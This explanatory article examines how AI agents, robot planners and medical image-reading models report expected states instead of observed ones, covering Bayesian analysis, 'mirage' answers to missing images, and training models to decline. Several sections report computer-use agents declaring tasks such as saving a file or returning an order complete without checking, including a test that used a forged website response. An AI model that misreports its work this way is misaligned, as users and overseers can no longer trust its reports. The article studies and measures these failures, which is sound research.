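# When AI agents, robots and medical image readers report what they expect instead of what is there

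## What it means for a model to report the expected state

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text, and sometimes actions. People use these models to operate software through screenshots, plan what a household robot should do, and draft reports on medical scans. Each job requires the model to describe the current state of something, such as whether a file is on the disk, what a kitchen contains, or whether a lung is intact. Some of its errors describe the usual state when the image shows something else.

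Anthropic offers a tool that lets its Claude models operate a desktop. The model requests an action, such as a click or a screenshot, and a program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops requesting actions. One of the example tasks is to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Suppose the model clicks just beside the Save button, nothing happens, and the model reports that it saved the picture. Anthropic's documentation, *Computer use tool*, warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking the results. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that work through the screen with agents that work through typed commands, describes several runs in which agents took a plausible series of steps and immediately declared success without confirming the saved state.

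The second case is a robot told to put the knives in the dishwasher in a kitchen that has no dishwasher. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses this hypothetical example to explain the danger. The planning model may include the dishwasher in its plan anyway, and the robot may then put sharp knives in an empty cabinet or press buttons on a bare wall. In the paper's simulated homes, language models did set goals involving absent appliances, such as a washing machine that the experimenters had deleted from the scene.

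The third case involves a 26-year-old man who came to an emergency department in Seoul with chest pain. His X-ray showed a large pneumothorax on the right side, meaning that air around the lung had collapsed it. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, ran five report-writing models on the image. Four reported the pneumothorax. Lingshu, an open model from Alibaba, missed it, along with the other eight pneumothoraces among the study's 478 patients.

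### How image and text become a sentence

Many of these models share a basic design. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, an adapter converts the numbers into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the instruction and the text so far. The software picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it and runs the model again.

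This procedure does not separate words that describe the image from words that merely fit the sentence. After "No pleural effusion or", "pneumothorax" is a likely next word whatever the X-ray shows, because radiologists so often write the two together. *RadJEPA* (2026), a paper on an image encoder for chest X-rays, gives examples of generated reports that rule out both pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax in patients who plainly had an effusion.

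Some systems add a step between the image and the language model. In the standard form of the planner that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, a perception module converts the camera image into a text list of objects and their states, and the language model receives this list instead of the image. The same problem occurs, since the plan includes a dishwasher that isn't on the list.

A model's *prior* is what it would say is likely before it looks at a particular image. One way to measure it is to ask the question without the image. The *base rate* is how often a state or finding occurs in the cases a system encounters. In Lim and colleagues' study of emergency patients who had fever or respiratory symptoms and a CT scan, the base rate of pneumothorax was 9 in 478, or 1.9%. The rate would differ at another clinic. A model's prior comes from its training data and the wording of the request,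 so it can differ greatly from the base rate where the model is used.

The expected state is not always the healthy or successful one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images without supplying any. The resulting mirages (confident descriptions of absent images) leaned towards disease, apparently because a request for a diagnosis makes the model more likely to give one.

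A *prior-driven report* is a statement about an image or scene that is based on what the model expected rather than on the visual evidence, whether or not the statement is true.

### Weighing a screenshot against the odds

Bayes' rule fixes how far an observation should move a prior. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

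posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one state of the world than under another.

Take the Save button again, with numbers chosen purely for illustration. Clicks succeed 97% of the time, so the prior odds of success are 97:3, or about 32. A successful click normally opens a dialog, but in 5% of successes the screenshot shows none, perhaps because the software took it too early. (Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, name network and rendering delays among the reasons why an agent's view can differ from the true state of the desktop.) After a failed click the dialog is missing 95% of the time. The model now receives a screenshot without a dialog:

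97/3 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 1.7

Odds of 1.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.7/2.7, so the model's confidence that the click worked should fall from 97% to about 63%. A model that gives the screen no weight stays at 97% and outputs "done".

Even when the dialog is missing, the click has succeeded 63% of the time, so an agent that ignores the screen is more accurate than one that reports failure whenever the dialog is missing. Of 2,000 clicks, 1,940 succeed and 60 fail. An agent that always outputs "done" is wrong 60 times. An agent that reports failure whenever the dialog is missing is wrong 100 times, because it mislabels 97 successes and overlooks 3 failures. The screen is still useful for deciding when to check further. The dialog is missing after only 154 of the 2,000 clicks, and those include 57 of the 60 failures. Opening the folder to check is clearly worthwhile when the chance of success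 is 63%, but hardly seems so when it is 97%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and in that form the rule describes real models fairly well. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage of text that supported another. They blurred the image and swapped out words in the passage by degrees, and fitted this formula to the models' preferences:

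log-odds of the text's answer = prior + *w*₁ × text evidence + *w*₂ × image evidence

Each evidence term is a log likelihood ratio, which the team measured by giving the model one source at a time. The prior is the model's preference when it sees only the question. Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The team fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then predicted cases in which both could be degraded. The formula accounted for 80 to 86% of the variance in three of the models and 69% in the fourth, Google's Gemma3. In the Save example, the probability of success would be 88% if the screen had a weight of one half and 97% if it had a weight of zero.

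The formula also distinguishes causes that produce the same report. A model can report "done" because it gives the image too little weight, because the image is weak evidence (a blurred or badly cropped screenshot, for instance), or because the prior favors "done" so strongly that it remains the most probable answer even when the evidence is weighed correctly. Barua and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4.6V weighted image evidence more heavily than text. The text was still hard to override because the passages stated their answer outright and so supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images. Qwen3.5 also gave the prior less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes. These experiments varied the text and the image but not the prior, so they are better evidence about how models weigh text against images than about how they weigh expectations against images.

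### When a prior helps and when it replaces the evidence

A prior is often useful. For example, a photograph alone does not determine an object's size, but knowing what kind of object it is narrows the possibilities a great deal. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tested models on such metric estimates from single photographs. On one of its two image sets, no open vision-language model given the photographs did better than ChatGPT 5.5 without them. Under Bayes' rule, a model should rely more on its prior when the image is dark or ambiguous.

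The model fails by giving the image too little weight. For the man in Seoul, the base rate put the odds against a pneumothorax at 469:9, or about 52 to 1. An intact lung almost never looks like a large collapse, so an image that shows one clearly should have a likelihood ratio far above 52. A faint line at the edge of the lung might not be enough to outweigh the base rate.

One sign that a model's prior has replaced the evidence is that its answer stays the same when it is given the image. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark of questions with images, about 42% of the models' errors repeated the option the same model had chosen without the image. The share caused by the prior is probably lower. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so some of the repeats must be coincidence, and a model that cannot read a diagram will also fall back on its first guess.

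In some settings, though, models give too much weight to the image instead of leaning towards the usual answer. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models photographs of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what color the object is *here*, the models were right at least 86% of the time. When asked what color a strawberry *usually* is, their accuracy fell to between 18 and 56%, because they reported the blue in the picture. But a blue strawberry is more conspicuous than a dialog that fails to appear.

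### True by luck

A prior-driven report can be true. If 97 of every 100 clicks work, an agent that outputs "done" after every click is right 97% of the time, but its correct reports rest on no more evidence than its wrong ones. If more clicks start to fail, for example after an update moves the buttons, the agent will still output "done" every time.

Accuracy scores cannot identify prior-driven reports. Identifying them requires changing the evidence and seeing whether the report changes too. *TerraAgent* (2026) did this for questions about remote-sensing images by removing the parts of the image that a model had cited in support of its answer. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, lost only 0.11 of its accuracy, so most of its correct answers did not depend on the evidence it cited. Wrong answers can also have causes other than the model's priors. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) includes cases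 in which a model described the image faithfully and then drew the wrong conclusion.

### Fabrication and omission

*Fabrication* is reporting an object, state or finding that is not there, and *omission* is failing to report one that is. The saved file and the dishwasher are fabrications, and the unreported pneumothorax is an omission. Writing "no pneumothorax" when the lung is collapsed also counts as an omission here, but it is worse than silence because it gives the reader an explicit false assurance.

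Priors can lead a model to invent findings as well as miss them. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, ran six models on 856 chest X-rays and counted 22,560 fabrications and 13,542 omissions. The models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity, and most often missed rare ones, such as pneumothorax, which they missed 71.2% of the time. We would expect this pattern if the frequency of findings in the training data determined what the models reported. It doesn't prove that explanation, because some rare findings may also be harder to see, and only 21 of the images had a confirmed pneumothorax.

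Most researchers call errors of this kind "hallucinations", but they define the term differently. Chakraborty and colleagues count any object or state that the scene does not support. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, count statements that the image contradicts or does not support, but not omitted findings. Lim and colleagues use the word only for information that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. When Lingshu reported a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman who had none, they classed the error as a false positive rather than a hallucination. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable, and "fabrication" and "omission" are safer terms.

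### Misperceiving and misreporting

A model whose report contradicts the image may never have registered the relevant detail, which is misperception, or it may have registered the detail and reported something else. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked for the difference inside ten models, using pictures such as a blue banana that a model may call yellow. A simple classifier could recover the visible color from the models' early internal activations almost equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. The strength of this early encoding correlated only weakly with which answer the model gave (0.20), while the margin between the two candidate answers in the last layer correlated much more strongly (0.85). In these cases the model had encoded the color, but its prior expectation outweighed it.

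*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) adds behavioral evidence for this. Even when five models had correctly answered preliminary questions about the visual evidence, their final answers were less accurate where the language prior was very strong, and rewording a caption to weaken that prior could change the decision. This affects which remedies are likely to work. Most existing ones assume that the model cannot yet use the visual evidence, according to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026). A better image encoder will do little for a model that already encodes the color blue but outputs "yellow".

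None of this shows that a model *knowingly* misreports, which would require it to treat "yellow" as false and output it anyway. A classifier that finds "blue" in the activations shows only that an outside reader can extract that information, and a badly weighted sum of the evidence is enough to explain the answer. An agent that notes a failed save in its own working and then tells the user that the file is safe would be stronger evidence of knowing misreporting.

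## Why a model can answer well without using the image

Developers train a vision-language model on examples that each contain an image, a question and the correct answer. Training makes the correct answer more probable, but it doesn't check whether the model used the image to predict that answer. When the answer is easy to predict from the question alone, a model that ignores the image can do nearly as well as one that uses it.

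### What ignoring the image costs in training

The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the average over all training examples of

−log *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*)

where *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *a* after receiving the question *q* and the image *v*. The loss on an example is zero when that probability is 1, and it rises as the probability falls.

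Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, derived the exact cost of ignoring the image. A model that uses both inputs does best when its probabilities match the true frequency of each answer for every combination of question and image. Some loss remains even then, because an image does not always settle the answer. This remainder is the conditional entropy *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*). An image-blind model, whose answers do not change with the image, does best by matching the frequency of each answer to each question across all the images that accompany it. Its remaining loss is *H*(*A* | *Q*). The best image-blind model therefore falls short of the best model by

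*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the image given the question, which is how much information the image adds about the answer for someone who already knows the question.

Suppose that every question in a training set is "Is there fluid around the lung?", that the answer is "no" 95% of the time, and that the X-ray always settles it. A model that reads the X-ray perfectly has a loss of zero. The best image-blind model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 and "yes" a probability of 0.05 every time. With natural logarithms, its loss is 0.051 on each "no" and 3.0 on each "yes", which averages to

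0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 3.0 ≈ 0.20

A model that gave each answer a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Learning the base rate removes about 70% of that loss without using the image, and the resulting model is right 95% of the time but misses every patient with fluid. The lowest possible loss without the image would be 0.69 if the answers were split evenly and 0.056 if 99% of them were "no".

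Ignoring the image also adds less loss when the image is hard to read. If a telltale shadow appears in 90% of the X-rays with fluid and 5% of those without, the best possible reader has a loss of about 0.095, and ignoring the image adds only about 0.10 to that.

The equation is exact, but it assumes a model that can represent any set of probabilities and an unlimited supply of examples. It also implies that an image-blind model has a higher loss than the best model that uses the image whenever the image carries any information. But real training stops short of the minimum loss, and when the gap between the two models is small, a low loss is not evidence that a model uses the image. Ahmed and colleagues note that their proof does not show that training produces an image-blind model. They do expect training to favor one, because developers usually start from a language model trained on enormous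 amounts of text. That model already predicts answers well from the question, which leaves the visual part less to learn from.

Images help much more with some kinds of question than with others. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without the images. The table shows the models' average accuracy on six of the benchmarks.

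| Benchmark | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 31% | 67% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) | 41% | 43% |

These differences are only a rough guide to *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*), because they also depend on how well the models read the images. A model that cannot interpret a microscope slide gains nothing from it, however informative the slide is. The averages also leave out empty responses, and GPT-5.5 gave an empty response to 79% of the questions without images. Still, many medical questions describe the patient in enough detail to suggest the answer, whereas nobody can work out the total on an invoice from the question alone.

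### What the model does when the image is missing or wrong

In the training data that Ahmed and colleagues consider, every question comes with the image it is about. The loss is an average over those examples, so it does not depend on what the model does with a blank image, another patient's scan or no image at all. Two models that behave identically on the training examples have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is missing and the other invents a diagnosis. Some collections of visual questions do include unanswerable ones, so this argument may not apply to every commercial model.

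A model still has to output something when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues assume that it behaves as if it averaged its answers over the images that the question makes likely:

*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = sum over images *v* of *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) × *p̂*(*v* | *q*)

*p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the model's implicit estimate of how often image *v* accompanies question *q*. If one kind of image dominates this estimate, the model in effect answers the question about that kind of image.

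Suppose the model gets the earlier question about fluid without an X-ray. With an X-ray, it would give "yes" a probability of 0.9 if there were fluid and 0.05 if there were none. If it implicitly expects fluid in 30% of such X-rays, its average probability of "yes" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.31, so it answers "no". If the wording of the question raises that expectation to 70%, the average is about 0.65 and it answers "yes".

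Nobody has proved that this averaging happens. It would explain why invented findings tend to be striking, since people mostly collect and ask about images that show something of interest. But a model could also go straight from the wording of a question to an answer, without forming anything like an imagined picture.

### The mirage study

The mirage study by Asadi and colleagues at Stanford measured how often models answer questions about images they were not given. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and skin lesions to license plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. Every question refers to an image, such as one asking what type of fracture is visible, but the researchers attached no images and did not mention that they were missing. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless it pointed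 out the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The details were often very specific. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' consumer apps than through the interfaces for programmers, but adding a line stating that one image was attached largely removed the difference.

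An automated judge that reads only the response can misclassify it. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging prompt to a different model and compared its verdicts with human labels. The judge overcounted mirages when the tested model had received an unrelated image, partly because it gave no credit for accurate descriptions of that image. Its verdicts on blank images agreed well with the human labels. Phantom-0 supplies no image, so this problem should affect its results less.

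Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six standard benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images, and the medical benchmarks were among the most affected. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept about 71% of its accuracy. This ratio doesn't account for chance. MicroVQA offers up to five options, so random guessing would get about 20% of the questions right, and on yes-or-no questions it would get about half right.

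A further experiment avoids that objection. The team took Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba that cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every large multimodal model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the test. The wording of the questions and answer options evidently reveals much of the answer, and a model trained on such data can lower its loss a long way without learning to read an X-ray.

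How researchers remove the image also matters. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when the prompt told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, it scored higher without the notice in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues conclude that a model that proceeds as if it had an image draws on patterns that it does not use when openly guessing. That is plausible, but they tested one model and did not examine its internal workings, and the extra instruction might have made it more cautious. Either way, researchers who try to screen out questions that can be answered without the image by asking a model to guess will probably let too many through.

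Gemini 3 Pro invented diseases more often than it answered "normal" for all five kinds of image tested: skin moles, heart tracings, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. It received each request 200 times, with a line stating that one image was attached when none was. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the invented diseases included heart attacks that need immediate treatment, melanoma and other cancers. By contrast, GPT-5 reported clear lungs when asked in Phantom-0 whether a chest X-ray had any abnormal findings. Models trained on hospital reports also often default to normal findings, even when they have the image.

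### Rates on newer models

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on a benchmark of chart questions with all the charts removed. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model was at first more likely than its predecessors to invent answers. This was partly because some prompts required a fixed format, such as a single integer, which left no room to say that the chart was missing. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where an instruction to answer directly raised the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45% to 90%. Software that processes a model's output often requires formats like these.

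*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. It paired each question in turn with the right image, a different image from the same field, an image from another field, and a black image. The published rates are mirages as a share of all inputs, including the quarter with the right image, so they cannot exceed 75%. Counting only the wrong and black images, Claude Opus 4.8 produced mirages on 76%, Kimi-K3 on 92% and GPT-5.4 on 97%.

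These figures are probably too high, because the judge checked only for expressions of uncertainty and so could count a correct description of the wrong image as a mirage. They also can't be compared with the Phantom-0 rates, because giving a model a black or unrelated image is different from giving it no image. When the models were told to label the image as related, unrelated or blank as well as answer, the share of unsuitable images they missed fell to 15% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16% for Kimi-K3 and 24% for GPT-5.4. This suggests that the strongest models can often recognize an unsuitable image but do not reliably act on it unless prompted. Weaker models improved much less, and the small open model BLIP2 labeled every image as related.

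Miah and colleagues also built a filter that checks the image before the model answers. It uses CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to compare the question with small patches of the image at each of CLIP's processing layers. The best-matching patches tend to grow more similar to the question in the later layers if the image is suitable, but mostly do not if it is unrelated. The filter let through 10% of the unsuitable images and needed no training of its own. But on ReXVQA it did no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another one, so it would give a hospital little protection against attaching the wrong patient's X-ray to a request.

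### Training models to decline

If models invent answers because training never covers missing or mismatched images, adding such examples should help. Ahmed and colleagues took 3,000 questions from ten fields and paired each with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. For the last three, the target answer was a refusal to answer. Before this training, they adjusted the part of the model that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that the internal representation of a question was closer to its own image's representation than to those of other images.

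They applied this procedure to ten open models, some several times with different random seeds, and tested them on 1,000 new questions. The share of blank and wrong images that led to a mirage fell in all 15 cases, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, it fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another field, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. The automated judge overestimated mirages here too, but people who labeled a sample of responses found a similar drop.

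Training also made the models decline more valid questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% of them before training and between 3.5 and 25.0% afterwards, depending on the run. In one run the open model InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9 to 35.9%. Some of this variation comes from differences in the threshold for refusing, which can be adjusted after training. In one Qwen run, making the first word of a refusal slightly less probable cut wrongful refusals from 29.2 to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0 to 10.3%.

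When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on valid images alone, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. This is good evidence that gaps in the training data cause mirages, since more of the ordinary data made the problem worse. Adding black images to the valid ones eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate above 90% on wrong images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left a mirage rate of 77.3%.

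The evidence for the remedy based on the loss gap is weaker. The preliminary adjustment was meant to reward the model for using the image, but alone it raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In one run, the declining examples worked as well without the adjustment (6.1% against 6.0%) and caused fewer wrongful refusals. In a preliminary experiment, the version that the mathematics describes left the mirage rate near its original level. These results don't contradict the equation for the extra loss from ignoring the image, but they suggest that what models do without a valid image depends mainly on whether training covered that situation.

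### What a no-image test shows about answers with the image

Running a benchmark without its images is a good way to examine it. If models still score well, a high score does not demonstrate visual skill. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark for vision-language models, includes such a run, and another that keeps the image but removes the question. Researchers have also run driving models without camera images.

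The test is weaker evidence of what a model does when it has the image. A model that always answers "no" to the question about fluid and a model that reads X-rays perfectly but falls back on "no" without one give the same answers in a no-image test, yet the first misses every patient with fluid and the second misses none. Training on valid images alone also does not determine what a model does without one, as argued earlier from the loss, so a model can invent images freely and still read real ones well. A model can also learn to decline when the image is missing without getting better at using real ones. Qwen's training to decline had no measurable effect on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image (56.7% after training, 56.2% before).

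One analysis by Asadi and colleagues shows that models sometimes do use images. They deleted every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. Any of these models would score zero on the remaining questions if it repeated its no-image answers. With the images, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right, so it clearly used the pictures there. On the remaining MicroVQA questions it got 15.4%, which is below the score expected from random guessing. Those questions may be hard, but the result gives little sign that the model made much use of the microscope images.

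In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while the image was present. A single response doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they compared it with the model's response to the same question without the image. They labeled the original response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if it responded that it could not answer. They left out the cases in between. They reworded each question in four ways and, for the main comparison, kept the questions where rewording changed the label, so that the two groups had the same images and nearly the same text.

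Simple classifiers then predicted the label from the models' internal activations. Those using activations from the main processing stream were right 57 to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 45 to 67% of the time, so the activations seem to contain information that the text does not. Classifiers that used the difference between the activations with and without the image were right 71 to 97% of the time. That is less surprising, because the labels came from comparing responses with and without the image.

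The study's main weakness is its labels. If a model correctly reads a clear X-ray but would also have guessed that it was clear without seeing it, the response counts as mirage-like. The study therefore shows that the activations carry some information about whether the image changed the response, but not that the model ignored the image whenever the response stayed the same. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

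They suggest that two different processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it builds an internal representation of an image that is not there and answers from that, much as the averaging formula assumes. Their evidence is indirect. Mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, where almost all the questions need the image and the wording made the correct answer less probable than an empty prompt did. The signal was weaker on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, where the wording helped, which might mean that both processes were at work. If the distinction is real, removing telltale wording from training data would reduce only the mirages that come from text. To test the distinction, the team would need to change the suspected internal representations and check whether the answers change too, which they have not yet done.

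## How computer-use agents come to believe that a failed action worked

A computer-use agent normally gets a new screenshot after each action, so it rarely has to work without an image. It can still report that a file was saved when it wasn't. The screenshot may be out of date or may not show the relevant part of the computer, and the agent may give more weight to its own earlier text than to the screenshot.

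### The loop

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, distinguish the environment's state from the agent's. The environment's state is the actual condition of the computer, including which window receives the keystrokes and what is still loading. The agent's state is the information available to the model, which consists of the instruction, screenshots, its earlier reasoning and a record of past actions. The agent goes wrong when the two states no longer match.

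One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. An observation tool captures the screen, either as a screenshot or as a text list of the buttons and fields on it.
2. The program adds this to the model's context, and the model writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as a click at certain coordinates.
3. An action tool turns the request into a real mouse or keyboard event.
4. A feedback tool returns a message about the result, and the next turn begins with a new observation.

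Saying that an agent "believes" a file is saved is shorthand for saying that its text and later actions take the save for granted. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of embodied agents (models that move around and handle objects), gives a reason to be cautious with the word. Some agents in the study reported success after making no progress at all. They may have misjudged the situation or used the success report as a default way to end the episode, and the test could not distinguish between these explanations. The opposite error was also common. The open model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported success and mostly kept moving around.

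### Clicks that miss

The model chooses a target from a screenshot and outputs coordinates, but the operating system delivers the click to whatever is on top at that point. Shao and colleagues describe how the desktop agent UI-TARS-desktop tried to send a greeting on WhatsApp. It typed the message and clicked where the screenshot showed the send button. Its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

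A click can also miss because the model has the wrong screen size. Another agent, Clevrr-Computer, always gave its model a screen size of 1920 × 1080 pixels. On a 1280 × 720 screen, a click meant for the center would go to (960, 540), which is three quarters of the way across and down.

A missed click often changes nothing, so the next screenshot looks like the last one. To detect the failure, the model has to take into account what did not appear, such as the dialog that normally follows a click on Save.

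### Screenshots that come too early

A computer needs time to redraw the screen after an action. A screenshot taken before it finishes shows the old state whether or not the action worked, so it is weak evidence either way. XLANG Lab, the group behind the OSWorld benchmarks for computer-use agents, found that the LibreOffice office suite could take a minute to open on first launch. Ordinary scripts, like agents, can wrongly assume that an earlier step has finished. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a setup script that pressed the down arrow eight times to place the cursor in a document. This worked only if the document had loaded, and the script did not make sure that it had.

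Feedback messages can make the problem worse. The agent software cua returned "success" for key presses before the operating system had finished updating the screen. A helper in the browser agent Skyvern marked each action as completed straight after requesting it, without looking at the page again.

Bayes' rule shows how much harm such a message can do. If a tool returns "success" every time it sends a click, the message is equally probable after a hit and a miss. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change the model's confidence. Suppose the model instead treats the message as ten times more probable after a hit. In the earlier example, the prior odds of a successful save were 97:3 and a missing dialog should have lowered the model's confidence to 63%. With the misread message, the calculation becomes

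97/3 × 10 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 17

and the model's confidence stays at 94%.

Taking a screenshot can change the screen. In an agent called computer_use_ootb, the screenshot tool closed a dropdown menu that the agent had just opened. The agent saw a closed menu, opened it again, took another screenshot and repeated the cycle indefinitely. The model read the screen correctly, and the screenshot tool caused the loop.

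### Changes that leave no visible trace

Some actions have their effect where a screenshot cannot show it. Desktop-Delta Bench, which Pillai and colleagues at NVIDIA released in July 2026, includes a formal model of this. It describes the state of a desktop at time *t* as

*s*ₜ = (*v*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *p*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

- *v* is the visible screen.
- *h* is hidden application state, such as the contents of the clipboard or edits that exist only in memory.
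- *p* is persistent state, meaning files, saved documents and attachments.
- *r* is the state of the running programs, such as whether one has frozen.
- *c* is the context of the task, including corrections and safety limits.

A screenshot *o*ₜ = *R*(*s*ₜ) is a rendering *R* of the computer's state *s*ₜ. Different states can produce almost the same picture. A saved and an unsaved document, for example, may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. The picture can also change when nothing important has, as when a cursor blinks. The model receives separate screenshots, not a video, so several events may occur between two of them.

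Saving a file changes *p*, and the agent mostly sees *v*. If the window looks the same whether or not the save worked, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct probability of success is the prior, which is 97% in the example. An agent that gives 97% is reasoning correctly, but it errs when it reports the save as a fact without reopening the file to check. Shao and colleagues found that a web agent, gemini-browser, declared a file-saving task done without having written the file.

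What an agent sees can also be incomplete. SeeAct, another web agent, had to find a column named "topics" that was hidden past the right edge of a scrolling table. It repeatedly concluded that nothing on the page matched, and stopped.

### The agent's own text

After clicking Save, an agent may write "I clicked Save and the file is now saved." That sentence becomes part of its context, and later steps can treat it as a record of what happened, even though the agent wrote it because it expected the click to work. If the agent would have written the same sentence even if the click had missed, the sentence gives no information about whether the file was saved, and treating it as evidence counts the original expectation twice.

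Agents also tend to keep text longer than screenshots, which take up far more space. One agent in the study by Shao and colleagues, autoMate, kept 20 high-resolution screenshots and reached an estimated 255,503 tokens, above a limit of 199,000. According to Pillai and colleagues, agent designs commonly use three screenshots at a time. With that design, an agent would lose the screenshot without a dialog after a few steps but could keep the sentence about the saved file until the end.

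The evidence that agents rely on such text is indirect. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item bought online. The researchers forged a response from the website saying that the request had succeeded. The agent declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the status of the order. The false record came from the environment, not the agent, but skipping the same check would also leave the agent's own false records uncorrected.

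The study also measured how often agents wrongly declared completion when the researchers had altered the environment. Four of the six agents that worked from text declared completion in 99 to 100% of these runs, and 54 to 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those had failed. Three agents that worked only through the graphical interface rarely got as far as declaring completion, and when they did, 65 to 94% of the runs had failed. The tasks were deliberately hard, so these rates will be higher than in ordinary use. A run can also fail because the agent misunderstood the task, even if every click landed where it should.

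### What Desktop-Delta Bench measured

Desktop-Delta Bench tests whether models can work out what happened between screenshots. People carried out 50 office tasks on a Linux desktop, in about 15 applications, while a recorder logged the screen, mouse and keyboard. A second person reviewed all 3,209 candidate questions and discarded the ambiguous ones, which left 2,013.

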